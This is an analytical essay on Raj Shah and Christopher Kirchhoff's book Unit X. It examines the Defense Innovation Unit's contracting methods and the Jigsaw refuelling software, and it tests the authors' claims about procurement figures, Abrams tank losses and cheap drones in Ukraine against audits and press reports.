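# Unit X by Raj Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff: the Defense Innovation Unit and the case for commercial technology in war

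## The book, its authors and the problem it describes

*Unit X* is a 2024 book by Raj M. Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff about the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office in Mountain View, California, that buys commercial technology for the US military. Ash Carter, defence secretary under Barack Obama, founded the office in 2015 as DIUx, with the x for "experimental", and the Pentagon dropped the x in 2018. Shah and Kirchhoff helped run the office from 2016. Their book is partly a memoir of that time and partly an argument that the armed forces have fallen behind commercial technology because of how the Pentagon buys things, and that the United States could lose a war as a result.

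Scribner published the 336-page book in July 2024. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, found its two halves quite different in his review, *"Hacking" the Pentagon to Unclog its Technological Arteries*. The first half closely follows DIUx through its early projects and its quarrels with generals and congressional staff. The second covers national AI policy, China, the war in Ukraine and the authors' work in venture capital after they left. Gerstell found this part informative but less urgent. It includes five pages of Shah's proposals, among them mandatory national service and changes to immigration law, which Gerstell thought good but "hardly novel". He wanted more on how to reform defence buying as a whole, and was unsure whether the subtitle, *How the Pentagon and Silicon Valley Are Transforming the Future of War*, was "descriptive or aspirational".

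### The authors and their interests

Shah flew F-16 fighters for the Air National Guard, in which he still serves part time, and co-founded a cybersecurity company, Morta Security. He led DIUx from May 2016 to February 2018. He is now managing partner of Shield Capital, a firm that invests in technology with both commercial and military uses, so he stands to gain if the Pentagon does what he and Kirchhoff recommend. *Ukraine and the Battlefield of the Future*, an essay they adapted from the book, lists American companies that helped Ukraine after the Russian invasion and mentions in passing that Shah had invested in one of them, the signals-intelligence firm HawkEye 360.

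Kirchhoff's background is in government. *Inside Unit X* (2024), a profile by Gates Cambridge, the scholarship programme that funded his doctorate, credits him with work on the official inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, a government history of the reconstruction of Iraq and the White House review of the Ebola response. He advised General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and later directed strategic planning at the National Security Council. After DIUx he worked on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that advised Congress and the president. In spring 2024 he spent a few months in a policy residency at the AI company Anthropic. He still advises DIU. His stake looks less financial than Shah's, but he is judging an office he helped to design.

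None of this makes the diagnosis wrong, and most of the diagnosis predates Shah's fund. Carter published the central argument in 2001. Shah told the book's opening story in May 2016, on the day Carter introduced him as head of the unit.

### The diagnosis

That story dates from 2006, when Shah was flying missions along the Iraq-Iran border, often at night and at about 500 miles an hour. He had no moving map to show him which country he was over. According to Arthur Herman's review of the book in the *Wall Street Journal*, Shah loaded civilian navigation software and digital maps onto a $300 Compaq iPAQ, a handheld computer, and took it into the cockpit. Shah said on *Silicon Valley and the Future of Warfare*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode with both authors, that several pilots in his squadron did the same and that such workarounds were common throughout the military.

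In Herman's version, the jet's navigation system could not show Shah which side of the border he was on. Shah's own account is narrower. Air Force Reserve Command's *Carter Announces Version 2.0 of Defense Innovation Unit Experimental* (2016) quotes him as saying that the F-16 had GPS but lacked software to show the aircraft's position on a moving map with the borders marked. This version supports his argument better because private pilots at home already had the feature, so nobody had to invent it. Yet Shah reckoned that getting it into the jet would cost many millions of dollars and take years. He likes to cite Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, who said that the Pentagon struggles to adopt innovations, not to produce them.

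In *Keeping America's Military Edge*, a *Foreign Affairs* article he wrote fourteen years before he became defence secretary, Carter (2001) explains why adoption had become the weak point. During the Cold War, he argued, the United States made up for the Soviet bloc's larger numbers with better technology, most of which came from laboratories and firms that had the American military as their main customer. In 1980 Western countries spent about $240 billion on research and development (in 2000 dollars), and the Pentagon paid for $40 billion of it, or one-sixth. By 2000 the total had risen to $360 billion and the Pentagon's share had fallen to one-twelfth, or about $30 billion. Global companies now developed much of the technology that mattered in war. The US military was a small customer for them, and potential enemies could buy from them too. Carter concluded that America could keep its edge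 only by absorbing commercial technology into its weapons faster than its opponents did. He wanted the Pentagon to spend more on research, hire people who knew the commercial market and buy the way commercial firms buy.

The defence industry was meanwhile shrinking to a handful of firms. In *Christopher Kirchhoff on Military Innovation and the Future of War* (2024), an interview on the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast Conversations with Tyler, Kirchhoff traced this to William Perry, a senior Pentagon official and later defence secretary. Perry urged defence companies to merge after the Cold War because he expected military budgets to be too small to sustain them all. Kirchhoff called the outcome "a disaster for the nation". It left five large prime contractors, or primes, which hold most major weapons contracts. He compared them to electric utilities because they work under such heavy requirements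 and auditing rules that they innovate slowly and overrun their budgets, though he granted that some of what they build is phenomenal. Carter's article adds that many industrial companies, including IBM, Texas Instruments, Ford and Chrysler, quit defence work altogether.

Kirchhoff's favourite illustration is on the book's cover, which pairs an iPhone with an F-35 fighter. In an interview, he said the Pentagon froze the F-35's design in 2001, when it chose Lockheed Martin to build the aircraft, and the jet did not enter service until 2016. Apple changes the iPhone's processor every year. As a result, a programme costing some $2 trillion produces jets with slower processors than their pilots' phones. He argued that this matters most if next year's AI reliably beats this year's on the battlefield, because the advantage then goes to whoever can replace it yearly. That condition is far from certain,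 and the comparison does not establish it. In the same interview, Kirchhoff also called the F-35 the most advanced stealth fighter of its generation.

Start-ups that might have filled the gap had good reasons to stay away. Kirchhoff said that a contract under the normal federal purchasing rules took 18 to 24 months to negotiate, and that a company wanting one had to build an accounting system to suit the Pentagon's auditors. A young company has to show results to its investors about every 18 months or run out of money. Venture capitalists therefore told their companies not to pursue these contracts, and Shah received the same advice at his first start-up. Kirchhoff also compared the Pentagon's $280 billion weapons budget with a consumer technology market of $25 trillion. The second figure is almost certainly too high, since it would be close to a quarter of the world economy, but even a much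 smaller consumer market would be far larger than the weapons budget.

Shah and Kirchhoff do not always give ethics the same weight. In a passage that Gerstell quotes, they write that many engineers had "deep moral objections" to building things that might kill people. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Shah played this down, saying that the obstacle in 2016 was business and that the engineers who objected were a vocal minority.

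The possibility of war with China makes the book a warning rather than just a complaint about waste. Mustafa Bilal (2025), who reviewed the book for a Pakistani journal of aerospace and security studies, counted 225 mentions of China. He quotes Shah and Kirchhoff's statement in the introduction that the United States "might very well suffer an outright defeat" in such a war.

### The founding of DIUx and its relaunch

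Carter became defence secretary in 2015 and soon had the chance to act on his own article. According to Kirchhoff, Carter was the first defence secretary to visit Silicon Valley in more than twenty years. He announced the unit in April 2015, according to the Department of Defense's *DIUx Fact Sheet*. Kirchhoff, then a Pentagon aide, ran the working group that drew up the concept. A small staff would work next to the companies (the office shared a fence with Google's campus) and look for products that soldiers could use.

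The unit did not do well at first, and in May 2016 Carter replaced its head, George Duchak, with a group of partners under Shah that included Kirchhoff. Mehta (2016), in *Carter Gambles with DIUx Direct Report*, called this a "tacit admission" that the original arrangement had failed, and Carter came close to saying so himself. In remarks the Department of Defense published that summer, he said the first year had taught the Pentagon about its shortcomings in dealing with technology companies and in the tools it had for adopting their products.

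Carter's changes suggest what DIUx had lacked. It had reported to Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, according to Federal News Network, so it answered to the system it was supposed to get around. Carter had it report directly to him and gave it its own contracting staff, a second office in Boston and a budget, with a request for $30 million in new money for the following year. He said he could not afford to have everybody report to him, FedScoop reported, but did it here to show how much the mission and quick decisions mattered.

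It is more accurate to say that Shah and Kirchhoff rebuilt the unit than that they founded it. Kirchhoff helped conceive it, but Duchak ran it first. Scribner presents Shah and Kirchhoff as the men who launched the unit, and Gates Cambridge says they co-founded it in 2016.

### How well the diagnosis holds up

Even hostile reviewers accept much of the book's account. *Big tech isn't gonna solve our problems*, a review in Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, grants that the technology in current weapons is often far behind what civilians use every day. But the F-16 without a map and the F-35 with its old processor don't support the further claim, which Gerstell quotes from the book, that "the US had fallen dangerously behind its rivals when it came to technology". They compare American military equipment with American consumer products,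 not with Chinese or Russian military equipment. Around 2020 the United States was spending more than $75 billion a year on defence research and development alone, more than the entire defence budget of Russia, Britain, France, Germany or Japan.

Carter's article connects slow buying to defeat by pointing out that rivals can buy the same commercial technology and may absorb it faster. In July 2024, Kirchhoff gave mixed answers on whether China does so. He thought China was ahead in testing hypersonic missiles, which fly at several times the speed of sound and can steer in flight, but that Chinese procurement had plenty of inefficiencies of its own and that the United States had a "breakout advantage" in generative AI. A reader can accept the book's account of slow buying and still think the case for "outright defeat" needs more evidence.

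Responsible Statecraft doubts that technology decides the outcomes Shah and Kirchhoff care about. They write of a world order that rested on America's ability to "unquestionably win wars". The review answers that well-armed American troops failed in Iraq and Afghanistan because their missions were unwinnable, and that better equipment would not have changed this. The objection is sound against the claim about world order but weaker against the case for better equipment, because a pilot near the Iranian border needs a map whether or not the war is wise.

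Laleh Khalili, writing in the London Review of Books in 2025, attacks the diagnosis on historical grounds. Shah and Kirchhoff say that the Pentagon and Silicon Valley "stopped talking to each other" some time in the 1990s. Khalili traces how military money built American industry over two centuries, from the federal armouries that pioneered interchangeable parts to steel shipbuilding, the transistor and ARPANET, the Pentagon-funded network from which the internet grew. She argues that the Pentagon does not have to woo technology companies, because they have seen how much the prime contractors earn and "Silicon Valley wants a piece of this bounty."

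Shah and Kirchhoff do not dispute that the military helped create Silicon Valley. Kirchhoff called it an irony that military funding had seeded the companies that gave the valley its name, and Carter made much the same point in 2001. By 2016, some technology companies were seeking the Pentagon's business while others, such as Google and Apple, had no need of its money. Palantir, a data-analysis firm that started with funds from the CIA's venture capital arm, sued the army that year over a contract, and the rocket company SpaceX had already sued the air force. Khalili notes that Shah and Kirchhoff welcomed both lawsuits because they shamed the Pentagon into rethinking how it buys. The rift was real for much of the industry, but some of the firms with most to gain from closing it had wanted military work all along.

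Bilal finds it ironic that Shah and Kirchhoff condemn China's policy of military-civil fusion as a mark of authoritarian rule, yet would copy it by bringing American companies and the armed forces closer together. Kirchhoff says the Chinese policy requires a company with technology of possible military use to notify the People's Liberation Army, which may put an officer on its board. Bilal is right that the aims are similar, but DIU offers contracts that a company can turn down. Kirchhoff also argued in 2024 against nationalising the leading AI laboratories, because he said government laboratories are where "good science goes to die". Bilal's criticism would be stronger if American companies lost the freedom to refuse.

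### Reception

The *Financial Times* shortlisted *Unit X* for its 2024 Business Book of the Year award. Andrew Hill, explaining the shortlist in Five Books' *Books by Raj Shah*, valued it as an account by people who "were doing the things that they describe". In *Foreign Affairs*, the historian Lawrence Freedman found the drama in the struggle with Pentagon officials and congressional staff who nearly stopped the unit. Herman welcomed the book's message that the Pentagon had put American technological strength to military use. Fred Kaplan, in the *New York Review of Books*, credited Shah and Kirchhoff with showing how a bureaucracy resists change and outsiders. Bilal called the book essential reading but one-sided, and said it caricatured contractors, uneasy engineers and Pentagon opponents. Sam Winter-Levy, in *Foreign Policy*, thought it "readable and insightful" but "at times hyperbolic",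 and rejected the subtitle's claim because commercial technology had not yet revolutionised war.

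## How the unit bought technology and who opposed it

Start-ups could not wait 18 to 24 months for a contract, so Shah and Kirchhoff needed a faster way to award contracts before they could buy much technology. *The Special Sauce* (Dailey and Rothzeid, 2025), an article by two former DIU contracting staff, puts the delay at 12 to 18 months, which is still a long wait for a company living on its investors' money. Shah told the Council on Foreign Relations that the average Pentagon acquisition took three to four years, though that presumably covers more than the negotiation.

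### Section 815

Lauren Dailey, a 29-year-old acquisition specialist at DIUx, found a way around the usual purchasing rules. Kirchhoff said on Conversations with Tyler that she had stayed up reading the new defence authorisation act, a dictionary-sized law, and noticed a sentence in section 815 that looked to her like "a giant loophole". When she told Shah and Kirchhoff about it in their first week, she had already written a 20-page paper on how to use it. She and Kirchhoff flew to Washington to see the Pentagon's lawyers and the head of acquisition policy, and two weeks later DIUx had permission to use it.

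Section 815 of the 2016 act concerns other transaction agreements, which are contracts the Pentagon can sign outside most federal purchasing rules. Congress first gave this power to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, in 1989 and later extended it to the whole department. According to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, the two sides start from a "blank sheet of paper" and negotiate their own terms. A start-up can therefore avoid building an accounting system just to satisfy government auditors. The law sets conditions, which the Pentagon can meet for a prototype by including at least one "nontraditional" contractor, roughly a company that has not recently held a contract under the full defence accounting standards.

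If the military chose the company by competition and the prototype succeeds, it can award a production contract without a second competition. This is the most valuable part for a small company, which can treat a small trial as the first step towards a large order. Dailey contributed a practical way to use this power, but "loophole" is a slightly misleading word for it, since Congress wrote it into law on purpose.

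### The commercial solutions opening

She and her colleagues called their method the commercial solutions opening. GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) describes how it works:

1. A part of the military brings DIU a problem. DIU staff work out what it needs and check that a commercial market exists for a solution.
2. DIU publishes a broad statement of the problem, without the usual detailed requirements. Companies have about ten days to reply, typically with no more than five pages or 15 slides.
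3. DIU and its military partner invite the most promising companies to pitch, ask the successful ones for full proposals, and negotiate prototype agreements.
4. The companies run their trials, usually over 12 to 24 months.
5. If a prototype works, the military can sign a production contract.

One competition can lead to several agreements. Hybrid Space Architecture, a project to connect government and commercial communications networks in space, drew 132 proposals and had produced nine agreements by late 2023. DIU officials told the auditors that they learned what was possible from the proposals, because the companies were ahead of the Pentagon.

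Kirchhoff says the method produces contracts in 30 to 60 days. DIU's target is 60 to 90 days from receiving a company's proposal, but GAO found that 85 per cent of its awards from 2016 to 2023 took longer than 90 days. The average was about 172 days, nearly three times Kirchhoff's upper figure. DIU kept the target but described it to the auditors as an ideal. The method still looks much faster than the one it replaced, since 172 days is less than a third of the 18 months the older method took.

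DIU has no target for the final step of moving a prototype into production. The military abandons many products at this stage, known as the "valley of death", even though they worked in trials. One DIU project was a small underwater drone to help the navy find objects on the sea floor. Two prototypes were complete in 2019, but the navy did not choose one and move it into production until 2023. A quick first contract is of limited use to a start-up that must then survive four years without a production order.

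DIU officials told GAO that such gaps arise partly because an office that wants a successful prototype can struggle to find long-term funding for it. To address this, Kirchhoff argued in 2024 for raising DIU's budget from $100 million to a billion dollars a year, so that it could support a programme long enough for one of the armed services to take it over.

### The refuelling software in Qatar

The unit's best-known early success began in October 2016, when Shah visited the American air operations centre at Al Udeid air base in Qatar. He went with the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers chaired by Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company. The centre oversaw air operations across more than 20 countries, including the campaign against Islamic State. When Schmidt asked a commander there what worried him most, the commander said he didn't want anyone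 to erase his whiteboard.

The centre used the whiteboard to plan refuelling in the air. Fast Company's *How the U.S. Air Force Learned to Code* (2018) describes a job that took at least three people eight or nine hours. One of them, known as the Gonker, entered data into a spreadsheet called the Gonkulator. Another arranged magnetic pucks and laminated cards on the board to show how long aircraft could stay in the air. A third, the Thumper, typed the results into the software that planned the day's attacks. Because the plans were unreliable, the air force kept spare tankers loaded with fuel and ready to take off.

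Shah had refuelled in the air over Iraq and knew what it was like when a tanker failed to appear. That night he called Enrique Oti, an air force officer at DIUx, and offered him a million dollars just to replace the whiteboard. Oti emailed squadron commanders to ask for airmen who could write code, though some who volunteered could not. He paired four airmen with four engineers from Pivotal, a software company, and by Christmas the team was in Qatar asking the planners what they needed. By April 2017 the planners were using the finished app, Jigsaw, which cut the work to two or three hours. Planners once had to wipe the board and start again when there was a late change, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that they could now move an icon and let the program recalculate.

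Fred Kaplan's review of the book contrasts the app's $1.5 million cost with the $745 million he says had already been spent on Northrop Grumman's unfinished system for the air force's operations centres. The $1.5 million figure is reasonable, since Bryon Kroger, an air force captain on the project, gave it in an article published by the Department of Defense, though Shah told Fast Company that the app cost $2.2 million. The $745 million was the price of Northrop's work, not the amount spent. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2017) reported that the development phase was due to cost $374 million when Northrop won the work in 2013 and that the price had since risen to $745 million. When the air force cancelled the contract in July 2017, Senator John McCain said it had spent more than half a billion dollars over ten years, a period that includes work from before Northrop took over, according to the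 Daily Caller News Foundation's *Air Force Cancels Air Weapons System After Sinking More Than $500 Million*.

The two projects also differed in scope. Northrop was supposed to improve the security and networking beneath 43 applications, and Oti said its contract did not necessarily include rebuilding the applications themselves. Jigsaw replaced one task, and its savings are a better measure of its value. Fast Company reported that the centre sent up two or three fewer tankers a day, at about $250,000 each, which would have repaid Jigsaw's cost within a week. Air & Space Forces Magazine put the saving at $750,000 to $1 million a week, so repayment would have taken up to three weeks.

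Jigsaw is a less obvious example of buying commercial technology, because airmen and hired engineers wrote it for a single customer. The commercial part was Pivotal's way of working, in which programmers talk to users constantly and revise the software as they go. The air force built on this with Kessel Run, a software unit that had about 100 people and had delivered five applications by spring 2018. Oti didn't think Northrop deserved all the blame for its failure. He said contractors had to build what the Pentagon required "even if they know it's not the right thing."

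### Opponents in the Pentagon and Congress

Shah has said that most of the unit's battles took place in Washington, and that he took sixty overnight flights there to fight them. Kirchhoff says that on their first trip, somebody shut off their government credit cards out of spite. But he also counts senior military leaders among the unit's biggest supporters.

Capella Space was a start-up building small satellites that carried synthetic aperture radar, which can produce images at night and through cloud. DIUx wanted to use such satellites to watch for North Korean missiles. Bilal reports that, in the book's account, entrenched Pentagon officials quietly derailed Capella's ideas. Gerstell treats the radar project as part of a pattern in which DIUx would solve a problem and then face opposition from a general whose long-running programme it threatened to make redundant, or from congressional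 staff who feared for a favourite project. Shah told the Council on Foreign Relations that people who had spent a decade on a programme costing billions did not want to hear that a start-up could replace it.

Congress posed a more direct threat. Appropriations staff, who help committees decide how much each programme receives, could cut a budget to zero, which the book calls "zeroisation". Bilal says a junior staffer could do this with one stroke of a pen, and that Shah and Kirchhoff had to survive near-fatal cuts. Shah says some staff held the unit hostage over unrelated grievances, such as Carter's decisions on airlift, while others saw people in Silicon Valley as long-haired hippies with no real interest in defence.

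These accounts come from the side that won. Bilal's complaint about caricatures seems fair here. He quotes the book's description of "two small-minded appropriations staffers" named Evelyn and Ed. In 2016 DIUx was asking for new money after a disappointing first year and wanted to spend it outside the normal rules, so a conscientious staffer with no pet project to protect could have doubted it.

Rocky Mountain Navy's *Book Shelf 25-5 ~ Unit X*, a review on a wargaming blog, lists seven conditions for success that Shah and Kirchhoff draw from these fights. An innovation office should work on critical military problems, use real technology, have strong support from above, keep a healthy irreverence, control flexible funding, both fight and win over entrenched interests, and build a team determined to see the work through. The advice is sensible, but support from above depends on who holds office.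 Carter left in January 2017. From 2018 the unit's director reported to an under secretary, and Congress did not restore the direct line to the defence secretary until December 2023.

### What the $70 billion counts

Kirchhoff told Conversations with Tyler that the Pentagon had acquired $70 billion of technology with the method Dailey pioneered. The podcast's introduction describes Kirchhoff himself as "responsible for $70 billion in technology acquisition". Shah said, more cautiously, that the money had come through multiple organisations and that DIUx itself had signed contracts worth "a couple hundred million" dollars in its first two years.

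GAO counted 450 prototype awards by DIU from 2016 to 2023, worth about $1.7 billion, or less than 3 per cent of $70 billion. DIU's military partners supplied more than 90 per cent of that $1.7 billion, leaving under $170 million from DIU's own budget. The production awards that followed had a combined spending limit of more than $5.5 billion, though the Pentagon may not have spent that much.

Neither man explained how he arrived at $70 billion. The figure is most likely the total for all other transaction agreements, whoever signed them. The Pentagon committed $62.9 billion through these agreements from 2021 to 2024, according to GAO, and much of it had little to do with start-ups. Lockheed Martin received $3.1 billion and Northrop Grumman $2.7 billion. The army's share in 2021 included $3.4 billion for developing a Covid-19 vaccine. Half the prototype money went through consortia, groups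 of companies and universities that a management organisation runs for the government. DIU helped make these agreements popular, and annual spending on them rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, but Dailey's competition was not responsible for all of it.

DIU's own record is closer to what Carter wanted. Doug Beck, its director from 2023, told the House Armed Services Committee that the unit had made 531 prototype awards worth $2.4 billion since its founding. He said more than 91 per cent of the 411 companies involved were nontraditional contractors and 68 per cent were small businesses.

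### How many prototypes reach production

By 2023, 62 of DIU's 450 prototype agreements, about 14 per cent, had led to production, yet DIU reports a success rate of 51 per cent. The higher figure covers only projects with at least one finished prototype, and it counts projects rather than agreements, so a competition with one winner and three losers can count as a success. The lower figure understates DIU's success because it includes trials that were still running. DIU officials considered a rate of about half reasonable for the risks they were taking. That judgment is hard to assess because GAO found that DIU had set production targets in some years but not in others. Three of its five performance goals lacked a measurable target and a deadline.

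The right to skip a second competition has also caused legal trouble. In 2018 the army gave REAN Cloud, a small cloud-computing company, a production agreement worth up to $950 million after a DIUx prototype, and later cut the ceiling to $65 million. Oracle protested. That May the Government Accountability Office, which rules on such protests, decided in Oracle's favour because the prototype agreement had not provided for a production award and REAN had not finished the prototype. The Pentagon could still use the method after the ruling, but it had to plan for production from the start.

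A flexible contract does not guarantee a good product. The army awarded Microsoft, which counts as a nontraditional contractor, a production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets. Technical faults delayed the headsets, and the army scaled the programme back after committing about $1.4 billion. GAO sampled 18 weapon systems that began with other transaction agreements and found that officials planned to use standard contracts to produce ten of them. Officials wanted a clearer view of the contractors' costs to avoid overpaying. The accounting rules that drive start-ups away also protect taxpayers, and that protection matters more as orders grow.

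### Two wider objections

Gerstell found no remedies in the book for the wider purchasing system beyond shorter procurement cycles and more of a Silicon Valley mentality. In 2024 he saw little sign that the Pentagon had stopped buying its major weapons slowly from prime contractors. DIU itself had said in August 2023, when it announced a new strategy, that its prototypes had had a limited effect, partly because the Pentagon struggled to buy new technology in quantity and DIU was badly placed to fix that. Kirchhoff wants the Pentagon to spend much less on older weapons such as tanks and aircraft carriers, but that largely leaves open Gerstell's question about how the Pentagon buys weapons.

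Khalili worries about what the Pentagon owns after it buys technology. In the London Review of Books, she argues that technology companies increasingly sell their products as services, so the customer keeps paying while the company retains control. The company can even switch the product off, as she says Elon Musk briefly did with Ukraine's access to his Starlink satellites. Dailey and Rothzeid recommend much the same arrangement. They want the Pentagon to accept commercial software that meets 80 per cent of its needs and to pay for it under the licensing models companies already publish. This would often be quicker and cheaper, but Khalili's objection is strong for software that a military operation depends on. Other transaction agreements allow officials to negotiate better terms if they think to ask. Another possible protection is to have the company train military programmers to do the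 work themselves, as Pivotal did for the air force with Jigsaw.

### The unit since 2024

Congress, whose staff had once tried to deprive DIU of money, gave the unit and its component organisations about $983 million for 2024, up from $185 million the year before. The Pentagon had not requested about $589 million of this, which was meant for getting technology into use. DIU still could not show how well it was doing. It had planned to set new performance measures by February 2024 but had none that September. It accepted all six of GAO's recommendations and said in May 2025 that a working group would set targets, but GAO still listed all six as open afterwards.

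Beck resigned in August 2025. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, ran the unit until Owen West became director on 2 March 2026, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. When West took over, the unit had about $979 million for the year, and the Pentagon had made it a permanent "field activity".

DIU's method has become official policy. In March 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made the commercial solutions opening and other transaction agreements the default for programmes on the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway. An executive order the next month directed the Pentagon to prefer other transaction agreements more generally. MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026), a paper from a non-profit that does research for the government, says the push for them accelerated significantly over the following year. Spending was slower to change, and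 GovWin's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025), a market analysis published in December, found no real increase in the use of such methods.

The term "commercial solutions opening" also covers more than it once did. JD Supra's *The Rise of OTA in Defense Contracting, Part 5* describes three current forms, one of which ends in a contract under the ordinary federal rules. Dailey and Rothzeid welcomed Hegseth's order, and both stand to gain from it, since Dailey now works for the consultancy Deloitte, which advises the Pentagon, and Rothzeid works for Shah's firm, Shield Capital. Even they warned that the method could become slower than traditional contracting, because officials who don't know it well tend to add extra process and more reviewers.

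## Have cheap autonomous weapons changed war?

Shah and Kirchhoff criticize both what the Pentagon buys and how slowly it buys. They argue that small drones costing a few hundred or a few thousand dollars can now destroy crewed machines that cost millions. A drone maker can change its software overnight when the enemy learns to jam its drones, while a tank or a fighter takes decades to design and replace. They conclude that the Pentagon should move money from tanks and aircraft carriers into large numbers of cheap autonomous systems.

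Shah and Kirchhoff go further in interviews and newspapers than in the book. Kirchhoff told Conversations with Tyler that drones had "probably" ended crewed mechanised warfare on land. In a *New York Times* essay of September 2024, excerpted by OODA Loop, he and Shah called the withdrawal of American tanks in Ukraine a "Maxim gun moment", after the early machine gun that signalled the end of the cavalry. The book is milder. In a passage quoted by Rocky Mountain Navy, it says that the Pentagon must balance refitting older systems with new technology against building new ones. Shah, a fighter pilot, told the Council on Foreign Relations that crewed aviation would not go away.

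### Piloted drones and autonomous ones

Most of their evidence concerns drones with human pilots. A person watches a video feed, picks the target and steers the drone into it. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Many drones fall in between. Some navigate on their own, for example, but a person chooses the target.

The excerpt that Kirchhoff and Shah adapted from the book calls Ukraine "the first full-scale drone war", but the drones it describes mostly have pilots or spot targets for artillery. One volunteer told them that a gun crew firing blind often needs 60 rounds to hit a target, while a crew with a commercial drone overhead needs five or fewer. The only mention of swarms that choose targets together is a forecast by Eric Schmidt. The *Times* essay blurs the difference between these drones and autonomous weapons by presenting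 the tank losses as part of a wave of AI-powered autonomous weapons. Even the admiring summary in DroneXL's *Drone Tech Revolution* (2024) describes the drones as "not entirely AI-driven".

Jamming is the best practical reason to expect more autonomy, because an autonomous drone can fly without a radio link to its pilot. Russia placed powerful jammers every six miles along the front, and some Ukrainian drones flew only a few hundred yards before they lost contact with their pilots. The book cites an estimate that Ukraine was losing 5,000 drones a month. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, put the figure at about 10,000 in May 2023. Ukrainian start-ups responded with drones that navigate by motion sensors and by matching camera images to the terrain. These methods let a drone find its way but not choose a target. Both armies also got around jamming without AI,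 by connecting drones to their pilots with fibre-optic cable.

Autonomy has advanced since the book came out, though not as far as Schmidt's swarms. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported in March 2025 that Ukraine had automated some drone tasks, such as the final approach to a target, but that fully autonomous drones were still an aspiration. Even this partial automation, she wrote, could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

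### What Shah and Kirchhoff saw in Ukraine

Shah and Kirchhoff visited Ukraine in October 2023 and described the trip in an *Atlantic* essay, which The Lowdown Blog (2024) reposted. They found about 200 companies designing drones, demining robots and remote-controlled machine guns, many of them in unmarked workshops around Kyiv. Kirchhoff put the number at almost 300 the following July. In a former electronics shop, they watched workers assemble an attack drone from commercial parts in minutes. On a test range in Lviv, they operated a surveillance drone that cost a hundredth as much as a similar Western one. A Western counter-drone system worth about $250,000 failed to disable it.

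Their most striking combat example is Avdiivka, where they say Ukrainian pilots used such drones to disable more than 200 tanks and other tracked vehicles. Russia still captured the town in February 2024. Shah and Kirchhoff acknowledge that none of the start-ups' systems "could scale in a way that altered the course of the war", and that Russia gained ground even when the start-ups were working at full force.

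The claim about overnight software changes is more persuasive, because Shah and Kirchhoff saw the conditions that make it possible. The programmers work a short drive from the soldiers, who report each new Russian jamming method as they meet it. This complicates the case for having the Pentagon stockpile cheap drones for a war over Taiwan. If software becomes outdated in days, drones bought two years earlier may be of little use unless somebody can update them all, and the programmers would be an ocean away from the fighting.

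### The Abrams tanks

Shah and Kirchhoff's most frequent example is the American Abrams tank. The United States gave Ukraine 31 of them, at about $10 million each. Kirchhoff said on Conversations with Tyler that the Ukrainians had removed all 31 from the front because Russian drones had destroyed a quarter of them. He was more careful with the Council on Foreign Relations, where he said "destroyed or disabled".

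In April 2024, an Associated Press report carried by Michigan Public (2024) put the losses at five of the 31 tanks, or 16 per cent. Kirchhoff's figure of a quarter may come from Markus Reisner, an Austrian colonel who follows the war closely. Kyiv Post relays his count of five tanks disabled by drones and three moderately damaged, or 26 per cent of the 31. Losses continued, and The Free Press reported that only 20 of the tanks survived. So Kirchhoff overstated the number destroyed at the time of the withdrawal, but the losses were serious.

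Drones were only part of the reason Ukraine pulled back its Abrams tanks. Officials told the Associated Press that Ukraine had sidelined the tanks "for now", partly because drones made it so hard to move without being seen. The War Zone's *Ukraine Situation Report* described that reasoning as hazy and suggested that Kyiv probably feared the propaganda damage from losing more of them. When Ukraine lost its first Abrams that February, Kasapoglu had argued in *Ukraine Military Situation Report* that the tanks were a poor fit for the fighting. Tanks work best in concentrated attacks that break through a line, but Ukraine was mostly defending, in a landscape covered by mines and artillery as well as drones. Ukrainska Pravda (2024) reported that Admiral Christopher Grady, the second most senior American officer, said the United States would help the Ukrainians rethink their tactics.

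Ukrainian crews later took the tanks back into action in Russia's Kursk region, and in October 2024 Australia promised Ukraine 49 more from its own army. Ukraine would hardly have wanted more tanks if they were obsolete.

### Bombers, carriers and the air force's drones

The argument is weaker for the larger weapons that Shah and Kirchhoff want to cut. The book compares the B-21 bomber, at a reported $692 million each, with Anduril's ALTIUS, an attack drone that costs about $250,000. The price of one bomber would buy nearly 2,800 drones. But a small drone can't do what a long-range stealth bomber does, and the authors admit that some essential missions require one. The ALTIUS is also cheap only by American standards, since Schmidt saw Ukrainian attack drones that cost $400.

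Kirchhoff's case against aircraft carriers rests on hypersonic missiles, which he says no ship can stop. These missiles are expensive, and few countries can build them. Kirchhoff himself told Conversations with Tyler that they were "incredibly hard to produce" and still essentially in development. Carriers may well be a bad investment, but his case against them has little to do with cheap weapons.

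Kirchhoff also overstated how far the air force had moved. He praised it for a "10,000-aircraft buy" of stealth drones, known as Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Foley & Lardner, a law firm, gives the air force's goal as 1,000 AI-enabled jets, which matches the service's own planning figure. The drones are meant to fly beside crewed fighters, so the programme fits the book's advice to combine old and new better than it fits the idea that crewed warfare is ending.

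### Has commercial technology revolutionised war?

Bill LaPlante, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, thought the start-ups were taking too much credit. "The tech bros aren't helping us too much in Ukraine," he said eight months into the war. He thought the important thing was to produce serious weapons in quantity. He added that anyone who heard a good story about a DIU project should ask when it would go into production, how many there would be, what each would cost and how it would work against China. Shah and Kirchhoff reply that he was "not altogether wrong", since Ukraine had shown the importance of tanks and howitzers. They count 30 start-up products in use at the front but call start-ups "only modest players" compared with the prime contractors.

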